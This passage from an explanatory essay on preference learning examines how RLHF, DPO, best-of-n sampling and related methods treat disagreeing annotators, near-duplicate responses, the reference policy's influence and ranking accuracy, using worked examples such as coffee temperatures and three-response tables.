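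*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* has a related meaning in voting theory, where it requires that adding a losing option doesn't change the outcome between the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests RLHF against this requirement with simulated preferences over three options, R, B and G. The policy almost always chose B, the majority's favourite, when training included only R and B, but almost always chose R when training also included G. The paper's alternative, a *maximal lottery*, chooses the mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival. It chose B in both cases.

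However, a maximal lottery would not have fixed the coffee example. Lukewarm beats each of the other drinks 56% of the time, so the lottery would always select it. Any method that uses only the pairwise win rates has the same problem, because one person who slightly prefers lukewarm could produce the same rates.

Duplicates cause a second problem under Borda count. A response's average win rate depends on its opponents, and adding copies of one response changes the opponents that every other response faces. In the example with three designs, nine copies of blue would be enough to lift blue above red. The scores of A, B and C, however, stayed in the same proportions after A′ was added, because one set of weights could fit all of their pairwise results. When no single set fits, the scores are a compromise that depends on the mix of pairs used in training.

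In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard method of fitting rewards is not robust to near-duplicate responses. In a case study, they used a language model to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies of some descriptions to the data, the highest average reward shifted from descriptions of romance to descriptions of art.

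Their remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies then divide one weight between them. In the Paris study, adding the copies hardly changed the rewards. The method needs a numerical measure of how similar two texts are and a definition of the full range of possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues point out that they built their example to show the problem, and that nobody yet knows how common harmful duplicates are in real preference data. Their weighting also doesn't address disagreement among annotators, so lukewarm would still win with one copy of each coffee and equal weights.

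### Strength of preference

A developer can estimate p* correctly from pairwise choices and still misjudge how much people benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but greatly harms the rest.

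Suppose that 30% of students value grant information at 1 and the alternative at 0, while the other 70% value the alternative at 0.2 and grant information at 0. Suppose also that students choose the answer they value more 99% of the time when the gap in value is 1, and 73% of the time when it is 0.2. The alternative then wins 51% of comparisons, even though it is worth only 0.14 to the average student and the grant information is worth 0.3. With only two responses, the 51% correctly reflects what people would rate best, but it contains very little information about how strongly they feel. Choice probabilities level off near 100%, so someone who cares a great deal can't add much more than one vote.

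Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*, the highest average benefit any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit of the trained policy. In the grants example, distortion is 0.3/0.14, or about 2.1. They describe ordinary reward training as modeling a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices, and then serving that user.

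Their bounds depend on β, which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value and is unrelated to the KL coefficient of the same name. The numbers in the grant example correspond to a β of 5. If each person supplies only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for some population, or about 2.5 in the example. Nash learning, which applies the idea of a maximal lottery to language models, roughly matches this lower bound. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β when training ignores the reference policy. When training must stay close to the reference policy, the worst case can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit under some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

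These results describe the worst possible population, so they don't predict the loss for any particular set of users. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden context changes the value of every response in the same random way, reward training generally ranks responses in the same order as their average value. The students' case doesn't meet this condition because their income affects the value of one answer much more than the other.

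### Recording who made each choice

The most direct remedy for mixed annotators is to record which annotator made each choice. In the coffee example, lukewarm wins both comparisons only 16% of the time when the same person compares it with hot and then with iced, but 31% of the time when different people make the two choices. With that record, a model can use this difference to detect that there are two kinds of drinker.

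Once the model has a preference distribution for each group, averaging the two probabilities for each drink gives the correct 42%, 17% and 42%. Averaging the reward scores instead would bring back the original problem and make it worse, putting lukewarm at 50%.

Dumoulin and colleagues suggest giving the reward model each annotator's ID, or facts such as age and location if these predict people's preferences. An ID only helps if the annotator has made enough comparisons to reveal their tastes, so it is no use for a new user who has made none. Personal facts can be used for new users, but they only help with disagreements they predict, and age might not predict much about who likes iced coffee.

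### Inferring groups from anonymous data

Without IDs, developers can try to infer the groups. Dumoulin and colleagues replaced their single model of the coffee drinkers with a mixture of two models, trained on the same anonymous choices. The mixture recovered both annotators' distributions, but the researchers had to specify that there were two groups, and the same approach failed in the sentence-length experiment.

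Other researchers are more pessimistic about the whole approach. Gölz and colleagues write that there is "no hope" of clustering users who are unlabelled and may supply only one comparison each. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with two annotators and two responses, any algorithm's output can be arbitrarily far from the annotators' average reward, even with unlimited data. This is again because choice probabilities level off. An annotator who prefers one answer by 10 units of reward makes practically the same choices as one who prefers it by 20, but replacing one with the other changes the two-annotator average by 5 units.

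The success with the simulated coffee drinkers is consistent with these results because recovery depends on the number of options. With three drinks, two groups have two unknown relative weights each, and the groups' relative size is a fifth unknown. Three pairwise win rates can't determine five unknowns. With five drinks, there are nine unknowns and ten pairwise win rates, so recovery at least becomes possible. The simulation had a continuous range of temperatures and only two simple groups. There are plenty of possible responses in language, but annotators usually see each pair only once, and nobody knows how many groups there are.

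### Distributional reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that judgments of the response differ depending on who made them or which instructions they followed. The method doesn't need annotator IDs or a fixed number of groups.

The researchers tested the method on a public data set from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When they combined the two parts, the rater's instructions became hidden context. The share of variation in scores that the responses could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the combined data. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict, but a developer couldn't have recognised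 it from a single figure, since 0.53 was the first version's result for the combined data and the second version's result for the harmlessness data.

The researchers then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model did so on 25% of the prompts. The distributional models did so on 31% and 32% when the researchers used their average scores. These rates fell to 20% and 13% when the researchers used the low end of each response's range of scores, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was about two points lower than the standard model's.

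This is useful evidence because the labels came from people following real instructions. However, the remedy is caution about disputed responses, which would favour lukewarm coffee. The method also treats the scores of two responses as independent, so it can't represent that the people who love hot coffee are the ones who dislike iced. In the three-drink example, wide and narrow ranges could fit the pairwise results equally well, so the method couldn't determine which was right.

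### Offering several responses

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) avoid the need for a single ranking by having the model offer k responses and letting the user choose. They prove that a suitably trained model can then win at least k/(k+1) of comparisons against any model that offers one response, and that no method can guarantee more in general.

With two cups of coffee, the guarantee is two-thirds, and a model that picks hot or iced at random for each cup achieves it. Half the time it offers one of each, and 83% of people then prefer one of those cups to a lukewarm one. Including the times when both cups are the same, it beats lukewarm in just over 66.7% of comparisons. The user's choice between the cups supplies the information that anonymous labels left out. Cai and Zheng suggest that a provider who wants to spare users that choice could have a smaller model predict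 it from the user's features and past interactions. That would mean collecting the information about individuals that the original reward model lacked.

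## Which distribution does RLHF train the policy towards?

Even if a reward model recovered p* perfectly, RLHF would train the policy towards a different distribution, in which each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by a power of its probability under p*. Researchers disagree about whether the reference policy's influence is a bias or a useful safeguard.

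### The optimum of the RLHF objective

The RLHF objective is the policy's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises it is

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z_β(x)

where Z_β(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives a short proof.

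 The proof takes logarithms of the formula and rearranges it:

r(x,y) = β log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z_β(x)

Substituting this for r in the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

objective = β log Z_β(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise, so π_β is the only optimum. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) call a distribution of this form "the common alignment target" in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, a paper on image generators.

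The following table scores four policies for the three-response example, with β set to 1 and figures rounded.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL from π_ref | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.213 | 0 | 0.213 |
| Optimum, π_β | 0.19, 0.35, 0.46 | 0.317 | 0.054 | 0.262 |
| Preference distribution, p* | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.580 | 0.585 | −0.005 |
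| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.916 | 2.303 | −1.386 |

A policy that matched p* exactly would score worse than the untrained reference policy, π_ref. Its reward would be much higher, but the penalty for moving so far from π_ref would exceed the gain.

### The reference factor and the exponent

When the reward model has recovered p*, exp(r) is proportional to p*, so we can rewrite the optimum as

π_β ∝ π_ref × p*^(1/β)

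Dumoulin and colleagues describe this distribution as a *product of experts*, a distribution made by multiplying others together. It differs from p* because it includes the reference policy as a factor and raises p* to the power 1/β.

With β = 1, the products for A, B and C are 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives the first row below.

| β | A | B | C |
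|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| For comparison, p* | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At β = 1, the policy still generates C most often, although C is the response the fewest people rate best. At β = 0.1, it generates A 98% of the time, although half of people would choose something else. A very large β keeps the policy almost identical to the reference policy, and a very small one puts nearly all the probability on A.

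No value of β gives p*, because the odds of A to B and the odds of B to C require different values. Training would need to raise the odds of A to B from 1:3 under the reference policy to 5:3 under p*, a factor of 5, which requires a β of about 0.32. The odds of B to C would need to rise from 1:2 to 3:2, a factor of 3, which requires a β of about 0.37.

An intermediate β of 0.34 comes close to p*, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, but only because this reference policy underproduces the popular responses by roughly the right amounts. Training can only raise the odds of the preferred response in a pair. If the reference policy generated A ten times as often as B, the odds would start above the 5 to 3 in p*, and every β would push them further away.

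Xiao and colleagues point out that the optimum does match p* if β is 1 and the reference policy gives every response the same probability. But a uniform distribution over all possible strings would generate almost nothing but nonsense. The condition that β is 1 also assumes that rewards are on the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

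### From a 51–49 preference to 100–0

Without the KL penalty, the policy maximises its average reward by always generating the response that most people prefer, even if the majority is small. For example, if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, the rewards differ by only 0.04, but the optimal policy never generates the second response. Xiao and colleagues use this case to show why some form of penalty is necessary.

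Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome *distribution collapse*. They stress that neither a better reward model nor exploring responses more thoroughly during training would prevent it, because the objective penalises any probability on a response with less than the highest reward. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

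The penalty prevents complete collapse, but if it is weak, the policy may still come close. If the reference policy generates the two responses equally often, the 51–49 preference becomes about 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, the less preferred response has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. This happens because a fixed difference in reward multiplies the odds by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β.

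GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this loss of variety often results from the objective itself rather than from a failure of the training algorithm. Besides the exponential effect, they identify a problem when several responses earn the same reward, which is common when a program checks answers and gives every correct one the same score. If the reference policy generates one correct solution 20 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β.

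GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give extra reward to good responses that the reference policy rarely generates, so that the optimum gives all the good responses similar probabilities. In the example, A and C would be equally likely at β = 1 if their reward gap were log 6, or 1.79, instead of 0.92. They report that this increases variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, a policy that spreads its probability evenly over good responses doesn't match p* either.

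*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference policy could generate. This is compatible with the earlier result, despite appearing to contradict it, because the proof sets no useful minimum for these probabilities. At β = 0.1, C has a probability of 0.0006, so a user would see it about six times in 10,000 attempts.

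Variety matters more for some uses than for others. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models RLHF as the same kind of exponential reweighting. In this model, RLHF improves outcomes when developers have a stable objective that matches what users want, but when objectives are uncertain, concentrating on one makes the policy less useful for the others.

### Preference collapse

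The reference policy can also suppress a minority preference, or even a majority one, without any help from a small β. To show this, Xiao and colleagues consider two responses at a time and ask what share of their combined probability each one gets. At β = 1, their result is simplest in terms of odds:

odds under the trained policy = odds under the reference policy × odds under the reward model

People choose A over C at odds of 5 to 2, and the reference policy generates them at odds of 1 to 6. The trained policy therefore generates them at odds of 5 to 12, so A's share is 29%, although 71% of people prefer it.

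The distortion grows as the reference policy becomes more lopsided. If it generates two responses at odds of 99 to 1 and people are evenly divided between them, the trained policy's odds are still 99 to 1. If 70% of people prefer the rarer response, its share rises from 1% to only about 2%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which a minority preference has virtually no effect on the model's output.

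A smaller β weakens the reference policy's influence. At β = 0.1, a 61% majority for the rarer response is enough to cancel the reference policy's 99-to-1 odds. But when the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the same β turns a 61% majority into a 99% share of the trained policy's outputs. Lowering β therefore reduces the distortion from the reference policy but exaggerates majority preferences more.

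Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided reference policies are by generating two responses to each prompt in a data set and comparing their probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response's share of the pair's combined probability was usually close to 0 or 1. The reward models' preferences for the same pairs were spread much more evenly.

They aren't sure of the cause but suggest it may be response length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token response is about 194 times as likely as a 150-token one. Responses of equal length can also differ greatly in probability. Over 100 tokens, an average token probability of 0.9 rather than 0.85 makes a response about 300 times as likely.

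These measurements show that the odds between individual texts are extreme, but they don't show that minority opinions disappear. Suppose a reference policy expresses two opinions equally often, one in a single wording and the other in 99 equally likely wordings. If we compare the single wording with any one of the other 99, it has 99% of the pair's combined probability, even though the two opinions are equally likely. If all the wordings of an opinion have the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. A 60–40 preference between the two opinions then produces a 60–40 split between them in the trained policy's output at β = 1.

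The collapse is more worrying when each opinion has only one or two likely wordings, as in answers to yes-or-no questions, because the odds between texts are then close to the odds between opinions. For longer answers, researchers would have to group responses by the opinion they express to tell how much of a minority view remains.

Changing the type of penalty doesn't remove the reference policy's influence. Xiao and colleagues show this for *f-divergences*, a broad family of measures that includes KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) considers a penalty that measures KL in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one, and gives the optimum as β × π_ref / (Z* − r), where Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example at β = 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45, close to the 0.19, 0.35 and 0.46 under the usual penalty.

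### Is the reference policy a bias or a prior?

Xiao and colleagues describe the reference policy's effect as an *algorithmic bias*. It comes from a model that developers have not yet aligned with people's preferences, and it persists even when the reward model represents those preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as *Bayesian inference*, the standard method of updating beliefs in light of evidence. The reference policy is the *prior*, the starting belief about which text to produce, and exp(r/β) is the evidence. The optimum is the *posterior*, the updated belief.

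Filtering produces the same distribution. Suppose we draw 1,000 responses from the reference policy and keep each one with probability proportional to p*. If we keep every A, 60% of the B's and 40% of the C's, we are left with 100 A's, 180 B's and 240 C's. Their shares are 0.19, 0.35 and 0.46, which match the optimum at β = 1. The filter can change how common a response is, but it can't add responses that the reference policy doesn't produce.

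Korbak and colleagues argue that this is why RLHF preserves the fluency and diversity of the original model. They give the example of a chatbot that must never swear. The ideal update removes every response that contains a swear word and leaves the others in their original proportions. If C contained one, removing it would leave A at 25% and B at 75%, as in the reference policy. The instruction not to swear gives no reason to change the balance between A and B.

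They also argue that the KL term accounts for much of RLHF's success. Maximising reward without it leads to degenerate text. A related method that minimises a different divergence, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF's. This is good evidence that a policy needs some information about what ordinary text looks like, but it doesn't show that the policy should also copy how often the reference model gives each sensible answer.

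These are two separate functions of π_ref, and much of the dispute arises because the penalty performs both. The reference policy distinguishes sentences from gibberish, which annotators' comparisons do poorly. When Xiao and colleagues trained models to match p* without a reference policy, the models struggled to write natural text, so the researchers had to bring π_ref back to identify meaningful responses.

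The reference policy also favours some meaningful responses over others. This prior helps if its proportions contain information that the reward lacks, such as which of two equally popular explanations is more likely to be true. It is harder to defend if the question is which of two dishes people prefer and the reward model already captures that preference. The 60–40 preference would then be better evidence than how often the reference model names each dish.

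The Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. The prior and the reward determine a posterior only once β, which sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence, has been chosen. The Bayesian view also doesn't explain why the average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence in one set of RLHF experiments.

Real training may also stop well before it reaches the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early can reduce the bias, but object that training still moves the policy towards the wrong distribution. The formula for π_β therefore describes the direction of training better than it describes the exact probabilities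 of a finished model.

### Two readings of the same labels

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims for the same optimum without training a separate reward model. It uses the rearranged formula from the proof above, in which the reward equals β log(π/π_ref), called the *implicit reward*, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on annotators' choices.

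If annotators follow the Luce rule, DPO leads to the same product of experts, π_ref × p*^(1/β). Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed this in their one-dimensional simulation. They trained a model that started as a broad bell curve centred on 0, using choices from the annotator with peaks at −2.5 and 2.5. For β values of 1, 4 and 16, the trained distribution closely matched the formula. The formula implies that the peaks become closer in height as β rises. The ratio of their heights, 2.7 for the annotator, falls to 1.3 at β = 4 and 1.06 at β = 16.

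However, their Theorem 2 allows another interpretation, in which DPO recovers the annotator's distribution exactly. The theorem covers any annotator whose log odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ equal Ω(y₁) − Ω(y₂), where

Ω(y) = f(y) × log p*(y) + g(y)

Here f is any positive function and g is any function. The Luce rule is the case where f = 1 and g = 0. The theorem is that if the model's choice probabilities use the same f and g as the annotator's, with π in place of p*, the training loss reaches its minimum when π = p*.

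As in the proof of Theorem 1, the annotator's and the model's values of Ω can differ only by a constant C at the minimum, so p*(y) = π(y) × exp(C/f(y)). Both distributions sum to one, so C must be zero.

DPO corresponds to f = β and g = −β log π_ref, so it recovers p* if annotators judge how much each response improves on the reference policy, rather than how good it is in itself. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest this could happen if annotators correct for the basic fluency of the text.

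The two interpretations can fit exactly the same labels. In the example, people choose A over C with probability 0.714. Under the Luce rule, this is because their preference distribution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which DPO at β = 1 distorts to 0.19, 0.35 and 0.46. Under the second reading, the annotators had the distribution 0.19, 0.35 and 0.46 in mind. They favour A over C because A's ideal probability is 1.92 times its probability under the reference policy, while C's is only 0.77 times. Applying the Luce formula to these ratios also gives 1.92 / (1.92 + 0.77) = 0.714.

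The policy is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the labels or the trained model which reading is correct. But the second reading assumes a lot about annotators. They would have to know, at least roughly, how often the reference policy generates each response, and their judgements would have to change if developers used a different reference policy. The distribution in their minds would also depend on β, which developers can choose after the annotators have finished. With β = 0.5, the same labels would imply probabilities of 0.33, 0.36 and 0.32.

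The second reading also uses p* for something other than the probability that people rate a response best. If the same values of Ω governed choices among all three responses, people would still choose A half the time. The recovered 0.19 would be the probability with which annotators think the model should generate A. That could be useful, but it is not A's probability under the preference distribution as defined here.

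*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that training reaches a desired distribution exactly if the reward corrects for the reference policy, giving positive scores to responses that the policy underproduces and negative scores to those it overproduces. For RLHF to arrive at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with β = 1, the rewards for A, B and C would have to be log 5, 0 and −log 3. To produce these rewards, annotators would have to choose A over C 94% of the time, instead of 71%.

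Dumoulin and colleagues also describe a modified training rule for annotators who follow the Luce rule. Its optimum is proportional to π_ref^(1−α) × p*^α, a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the policy from π_ref to p*, whereas lowering β moves it from π_ref towards the single response with the highest reward. In the example, setting α to 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.26, 0.34 and 0.40.

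### Rated best and best of n

*Best-of-n sampling* also uses a reward model to choose among a language model's responses, but it doesn't train the policy further. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. This response is the best of that sample, but it may not be the one people would rate best among all possible responses.

In the example, best-of-2 returns C only if both draws are C, with probability 0.6², or 0.36. It returns A if at least one draw is A, with probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. It returns B with the remaining probability, 0.45. In p*, A has probability 0.5, B has 0.3 and C has 0.2.

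The probabilities in p* come from variation in people's choices, whereas those in best-of-n come from which responses the model happens to draw. The reward model's ranking is fixed, so A always beats C when both are in the sample, even though 29% of people would choose C. If people's preferences were much closer, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, best-of-2 would still give the same result. Drawing more samples doesn't lead to p* either. Best-of-7 returns A 52% of the time, and A's share approaches 100% as n increases.

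*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n and RLHF both reweight the reference policy towards responses with higher rewards. RLHF's weights depend on the size of each reward, while best-of-n's weights depend only on its rank. When ties are negligible, a response's best-of-n weight is n × Q^(n−1), where Q is the share of the reference policy's responses with a lower reward.

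Gui and colleagues also prove that best-of-n is nearly the most efficient way to beat the reference policy. Its win rate is n/(n+1), and its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 2, these are 67% and 0.19. No other policy with the same divergence has a win rate more than one percentage point higher.

Here, a response wins if it has the higher reward, whether or not a person would choose it. In the three-response example, where ties are common, best-of-2 wins about 63% of comparisons with the reference policy, counting each tie as half a win. If people chose with the probabilities implied by p*, they would pick the best-of-2 response only about 53% of the time.

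## Does a higher generation probability mean that people prefer the response?

A higher generation probability doesn't generally mean that people prefer the response. A model may generate one response more often than another because people prefer it, but also because it is shorter, because similar text was common in the training data, or because it uses the most usual wording. Preference training adjusts the reference policy's probabilities without removing these other influences. People's choices affect the size of the adjustments more directly than they affect the final probabilities.

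### The implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in a paper subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". This implicit reward is the log-ratio of the trained policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, so the generation probability alone doesn't determine it. The difference matters in the three-response example, shown here for a policy trained perfectly at β = 1.

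| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | Ratio | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.92 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.2 |

Sorting the responses by the trained policy's probabilities puts C first and A last, the reverse of the human order. Sorting them by the ratios gives the human order. Dividing each ratio by the total of 3.85 also recovers p* exactly, giving 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For other values of β, we would first raise each ratio to the power β.

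Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such a log-ratio can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Developers therefore lose nothing by storing the reward in a pair of language models, but they need both models to compute it. If a policy with probabilities of 0.19, 0.35 and 0.46 had started from a uniform reference policy, its ratios would be 0.58, 1.04 and 1.38, and C would have the highest implicit reward. A response's log-probability can substitute for its reward only when the reference policy is uniform.

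The ratio also reflects preferences only if preference training produced the change. Yuan and colleagues' scores were ratios of this kind, but they came from training on human-written answers and barely predicted which response people preferred.

### Ranking accuracy

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often generation probabilities agree with people's choices. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of labelled pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. *Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward. In the table above, the trained policy's reward accuracy is 100% and its ranking accuracy is zero.

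Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because users see the text that the policy generates, not the ratio. They use ranking accuracy to study what preference training does, but don't recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

Most of the preference-tuned models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference data sets. The following figures are for AlpacaFarm, where guessing would give 50%. The length-adjusted columns use the average log-probability per token, and the idealised figures are medians over a range of β values.

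| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealised | Length-adjusted accuracy | Length-adjusted idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The unadjusted figures are below chance, probably because annotators tend to prefer longer responses, and longer responses have lower probabilities. Adjusting for length raises the figures to just above chance. The headline figure of 60% also includes results on the UltraFeedback data set, where a prompt counted as correct only if the model ranked all four responses in the right order. A random ranking would be right about 4% of the time, so these results aren't comparable with results on pairs.

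Reference models did poorly too, even though developers had probably trained many of them on the preferred responses. When Chen and colleagues themselves trained several models on preferred responses, ranking accuracy hardly improved. This makes sense because such training raises the probability of good answers without showing the model which answers are worse.

### The best possible ranking accuracy

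A policy can have a low ranking accuracy even after perfect training. Chen and colleagues calculate an *idealised ranking accuracy* from the optimum of the RLHF objective. If a share α of people prefer the first response in a pair, the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first response over the second by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). In the three-response example, the optimum ranks none of the three pairs correctly at β = 1, two at β = 0.5 and all three at β = 0.1, although the human preferences are the same each time. A low ranking accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that training has failed.

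The tested models' actual accuracy, however, was 19 to 59 percentage points below the median idealised figures. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers estimated α. When every rater of a pair agreed, the researchers set α just below 100%, which produces very large odds and almost guarantees a correct idealised ranking. If only a few people rated the pair, their agreement is weak evidence of near-unanimity in the population. The idealised figures may therefore be too high, but this can't explain why actual accuracy was so close to chance.

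All four models date from 2023 or early 2024 and have about seven billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found the same pattern in a model they trained with DPO. In almost half of the training pairs for which the implicit reward favoured the preferred response, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability. This is particularly good evidence that the two measures differ, because both came from the same model and the same pairs.

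### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

DPO training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy. Every implicit reward is then zero, and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.693, even when the reference policy makes the rejected response far more probable than the preferred one. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It depends on the size of this gain, not on whether the preferred response has become the more probable of the two.

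Chen and colleagues prove exactly how low the loss must go. If the reference policy makes the rejected response e^c times as likely as the preferred one, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most

log(1 + exp(−βc))

Suppose β is 0.1. If the rejected response starts out six times as likely as the preferred one, the loss must fall to 0.61, which is easy. If it starts out 300 times as likely, the loss must fall to 0.45. Much larger gaps are common when responses differ in length. If each token has a probability of about 0.6, a rejected response of 100 tokens is about 10²² times as likely as a preferred one of 200 tokens. The loss would then have to fall to 0.006.

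Training shouldn't reach such a low loss on most pairs. When 71% of people prefer one response, an accurate model predicts 71%, which gives a loss of 0.34 on a label that agrees with the majority. At β = 0.1, training to that loss is enough to overcome a starting disadvantage of about 9,500 to 1. To overcome 10²² to 1, more than 99% of people would have to prefer the longer response.

The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless responses. They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference policy had ranked them correctly. For Pythia, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had changed order by the time the loss on held-out data reached its minimum. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap between responses in pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only after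 the model had begun to overfit.

The gap between actual and idealised accuracy therefore has at least two causes. The objective makes some rankings very hard to reverse, and developers sensibly stop training long before the policy reaches the optimum. The experiment used three models with three random seeds each but only one data set, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their theorem, though, describes a property of the loss function and doesn't depend on the data.

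"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" calls the DPO objective "ill-formulated" for producing a high ranking accuracy. That is fair, but the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference policy, and correcting every ranking would require moving very far from it. It also isn't clear that low ranking accuracy harms users much. If a data set contains two 200-token responses that another model wrote, the policy may have practically no chance of generating either, so their order has little direct effect on what users see.

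### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Developers more often evaluate a model by its *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a baseline model's. Win rate depends on what the policy generates, whereas ranking accuracy depends on how the policy scores text it is given. Chen and colleagues compared the two during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses.

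Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose early in training, while the policy was still close to the reference policy. As the policy moved further away, ranking accuracy continued to rise but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still declining then, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the drop in win rate.

A second experiment varied the reference policy's influence on the loss from zero to twice the usual amount. The two measures moved together when that influence was strong. The researchers speculate that widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses too much damages the writing ability the model gained in earlier training.

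A model could rank every labelled pair correctly and still write badly, because the labels cover only a tiny share of the text it could generate. Ranking accuracy is therefore most informative when the model is close to the reference policy, because the labelled responses then resemble the ones it generates. This is one reason Chen and colleagues favour collecting new comparisons of the model's own responses during training.

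### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO can also lower the probability of the response that people prefer. Each update combines a push to raise the log-probability of the preferred response with a push to lower the log-probability of the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both of them fall, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls more.

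For example, suppose developers collect labels only for A against C. People choose A 71% of the time, and the reference policy generates A and C at odds of 1 to 6. At β = 1, DPO reaches its minimum loss when the trained policy generates them at odds of 5 to 12. Both of the following policies have these odds.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| First trained policy | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
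| Second trained policy | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

The two trained policies have identical losses, but the first doubles the probability of A and the second halves it. The second moves most of the probability to B, which isn't in any labeled comparison, so the loss would be the same whether B is excellent or terrible.

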